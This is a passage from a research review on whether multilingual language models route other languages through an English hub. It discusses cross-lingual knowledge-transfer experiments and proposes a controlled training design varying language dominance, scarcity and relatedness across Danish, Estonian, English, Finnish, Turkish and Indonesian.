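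### Similar structure and a shared space

These studies imply that models can develop a common structure without English, translated text or joint training. Finding such a structure in a trained model is therefore weak evidence for an English hub, because nearly every rival explanation predicts it too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of a common structure is 0.95 if the model works through English and 0.90 if it uses a neutral space. Observing the structure then multiplies the odds of an English hub by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

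Even similar structure within one model does not guarantee that it uses what the languages share. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, also trained models on two copies of English with separate tokens. They inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training text, with a known number of mentions in each copy, and fitted

accuracy in A = α + β_A · (mentions in A) + β_B · (mentions in B)

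The ratio β_B/β_A shows how much a mention in one language helps the model answer in the other, compared with a mention in the same language. It would be 100% if the language made no difference. For the two copies of English, it was −2.6% in a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% in one with 7 billion, both indistinguishable from zero given the noise. Yet a linear transformation could largely align the input vectors of the two copies, which shows that the model had learned the same structure twice without linking the matching tokens.

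Real languages did little better, with a ratio for English and Arabic of 0.9% in the small model and 5.9% in the large one. All these models were trained on equal shares of the two languages. Schäfer and colleagues found that copies align better when one dominates, so an English-dominant model might transfer more.

PWCCA and CKA both ignore rotations, so a training experiment should rely on MEXA and on patching within one model to show that languages share a space.

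### Small models and single runs

Most of these models have between 85 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and no study trained a model on more than 225 billion tokens, compared with two trillion for Llama-2. Size could change the answer in either direction. The effect of a dominant language on copies of English grew with model size, whereas Lim and colleagues found that larger finished models relied more on separate spaces.

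Most designs also use one run per mixture, so random variation between runs can look like an effect of the data. *Double Trouble* (2026) checks for this by comparing 310-million-parameter models trained on English alone or on English and another language. Adding the second language changed the relationships between English concepts more than changing the random seed did, with the largest average change in the middle layers. English is therefore not a fixed reference point across mixtures, and each mixture needs several runs.

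The largest gap is in the choice of languages. Apart from the single-language models, most of the studies that looked inside their models used languages with plenty of text, such as French, Arabic, Chinese and Finnish. None reduced the amount of training text in one language while keeping everything else constant.

### A decisive experiment

One experiment could vary dominance, scarcity and distance separately. It needs English and Finnish, a close relative of each (Danish and Estonian), and two languages from other families, Turkish and Indonesian. All six use the Latin script. Each model would have about 1.4 billion parameters and the same tokenizer, built from equal amounts of the six languages. The mixtures, in billions of tokens, would be:

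| Mixture | English | Finnish | Turkish | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English dominant | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Finnish dominant | 2 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Balanced | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Each mixture has two versions. In one, Danish has 2 billion tokens and Estonian has 100 million, roughly the amount of Faroese in MADLAD-400. In the other, the amounts are reversed. Every model is trained on 28.1 billion tokens, so differences in the total cannot explain a result. Training each version three times produces 18 models and uses about 506 billion tokens in total, less than the 800 billion that Leino and Tiedemann used for models of the same size. Their filtered Finnish corpus had about 20 billion tokens, enough for the Finnish-dominant mixture.

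The researcher would test Danish and Estonian as follows:

1. Check competence in reading and writing. If 100 million tokens are too few, a pilot run should find the smallest amount that passes.
2. Write test sentences in Danish and Estonian, translate them into the other languages, and keep them out of the training data.
3. At each layer, find which of the four larger languages is nearest, before and after subtracting the language means.
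4. Patch in states from each of the four languages and record which works best.
5. Repeat at regular checkpoints. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) saved one every 185 million tokens while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages, which is frequent enough to see when sharing begins.

The explanations for the centre predict different nearest languages, and the patching results should agree with them:

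| Explanation | English dominant | Finnish dominant | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| English is special | English | English | English |
| The most common language is the hub | English | Finnish | No leader |
| Related languages form hubs | English for Danish, Finnish for Estonian | The same | The same |
| Neutral space | No leader | No leader | No leader |

To find out what weakens the hub, we can measure G, the increase in similarity between a tested language and the dominant one relative to the same pair in the balanced mixture. Subtracting the balanced value removes the similarity that Danish and English, for example, would have anyway. Danish is related to the dominant language when that language is English but not when it is Finnish, and the reverse is true of Estonian. Averaging over Danish and Estonian therefore cancels out the peculiarities of all four languages.

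| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Scarcity weakens the hub | G is lower with 100 million tokens, whether or not the languages are related |
| Distance weakens the hub | G is lower for unrelated languages, even with 2 billion tokens |
| Scarcity matters only at a distance | G is low only for unrelated languages with 100 million tokens |

As an invented example, suppose that with 2 billion tokens G is 0.20 for related languages and 0.12 for unrelated ones, and that with 100 million tokens it is 0.18 and 0.04. On average, scarcity then lowers G by 0.05 and distance lowers it by 0.11. But scarcity lowers G by only 0.02 for related languages and by 0.08 for unrelated ones, a difference that a study of Danish alone would miss.

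G could also rise because a model represents a language better after 20 billion tokens than after 6.5 billion. Single-language models provide a baseline for this effect. The researcher would train separate English and Finnish models on both amounts, and separate Danish and Estonian models on both 2 billion and 100 million tokens. This would add 57 billion training tokens. If CKA between the separate models rises as much as it does within the joint ones, better representations explain the gain without a hub.

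Distance in this design still combines grammar with vocabulary, because Danish shares many words with English and Estonian shares few. Gaber and colleagues offer a way to separate the two. When they replaced each Arabic word with an English counterpart but kept the Arabic word order, the value of a mention in the other language rose from 0.9% to 12.6%. With a shuffled dictionary it was 3.0%, so most of the gain depended on matching meanings. Repeating the English-dominant and balanced runs with Estonian text rewritten this way would show how much of the distance effect remains when only the grammar differs from English.
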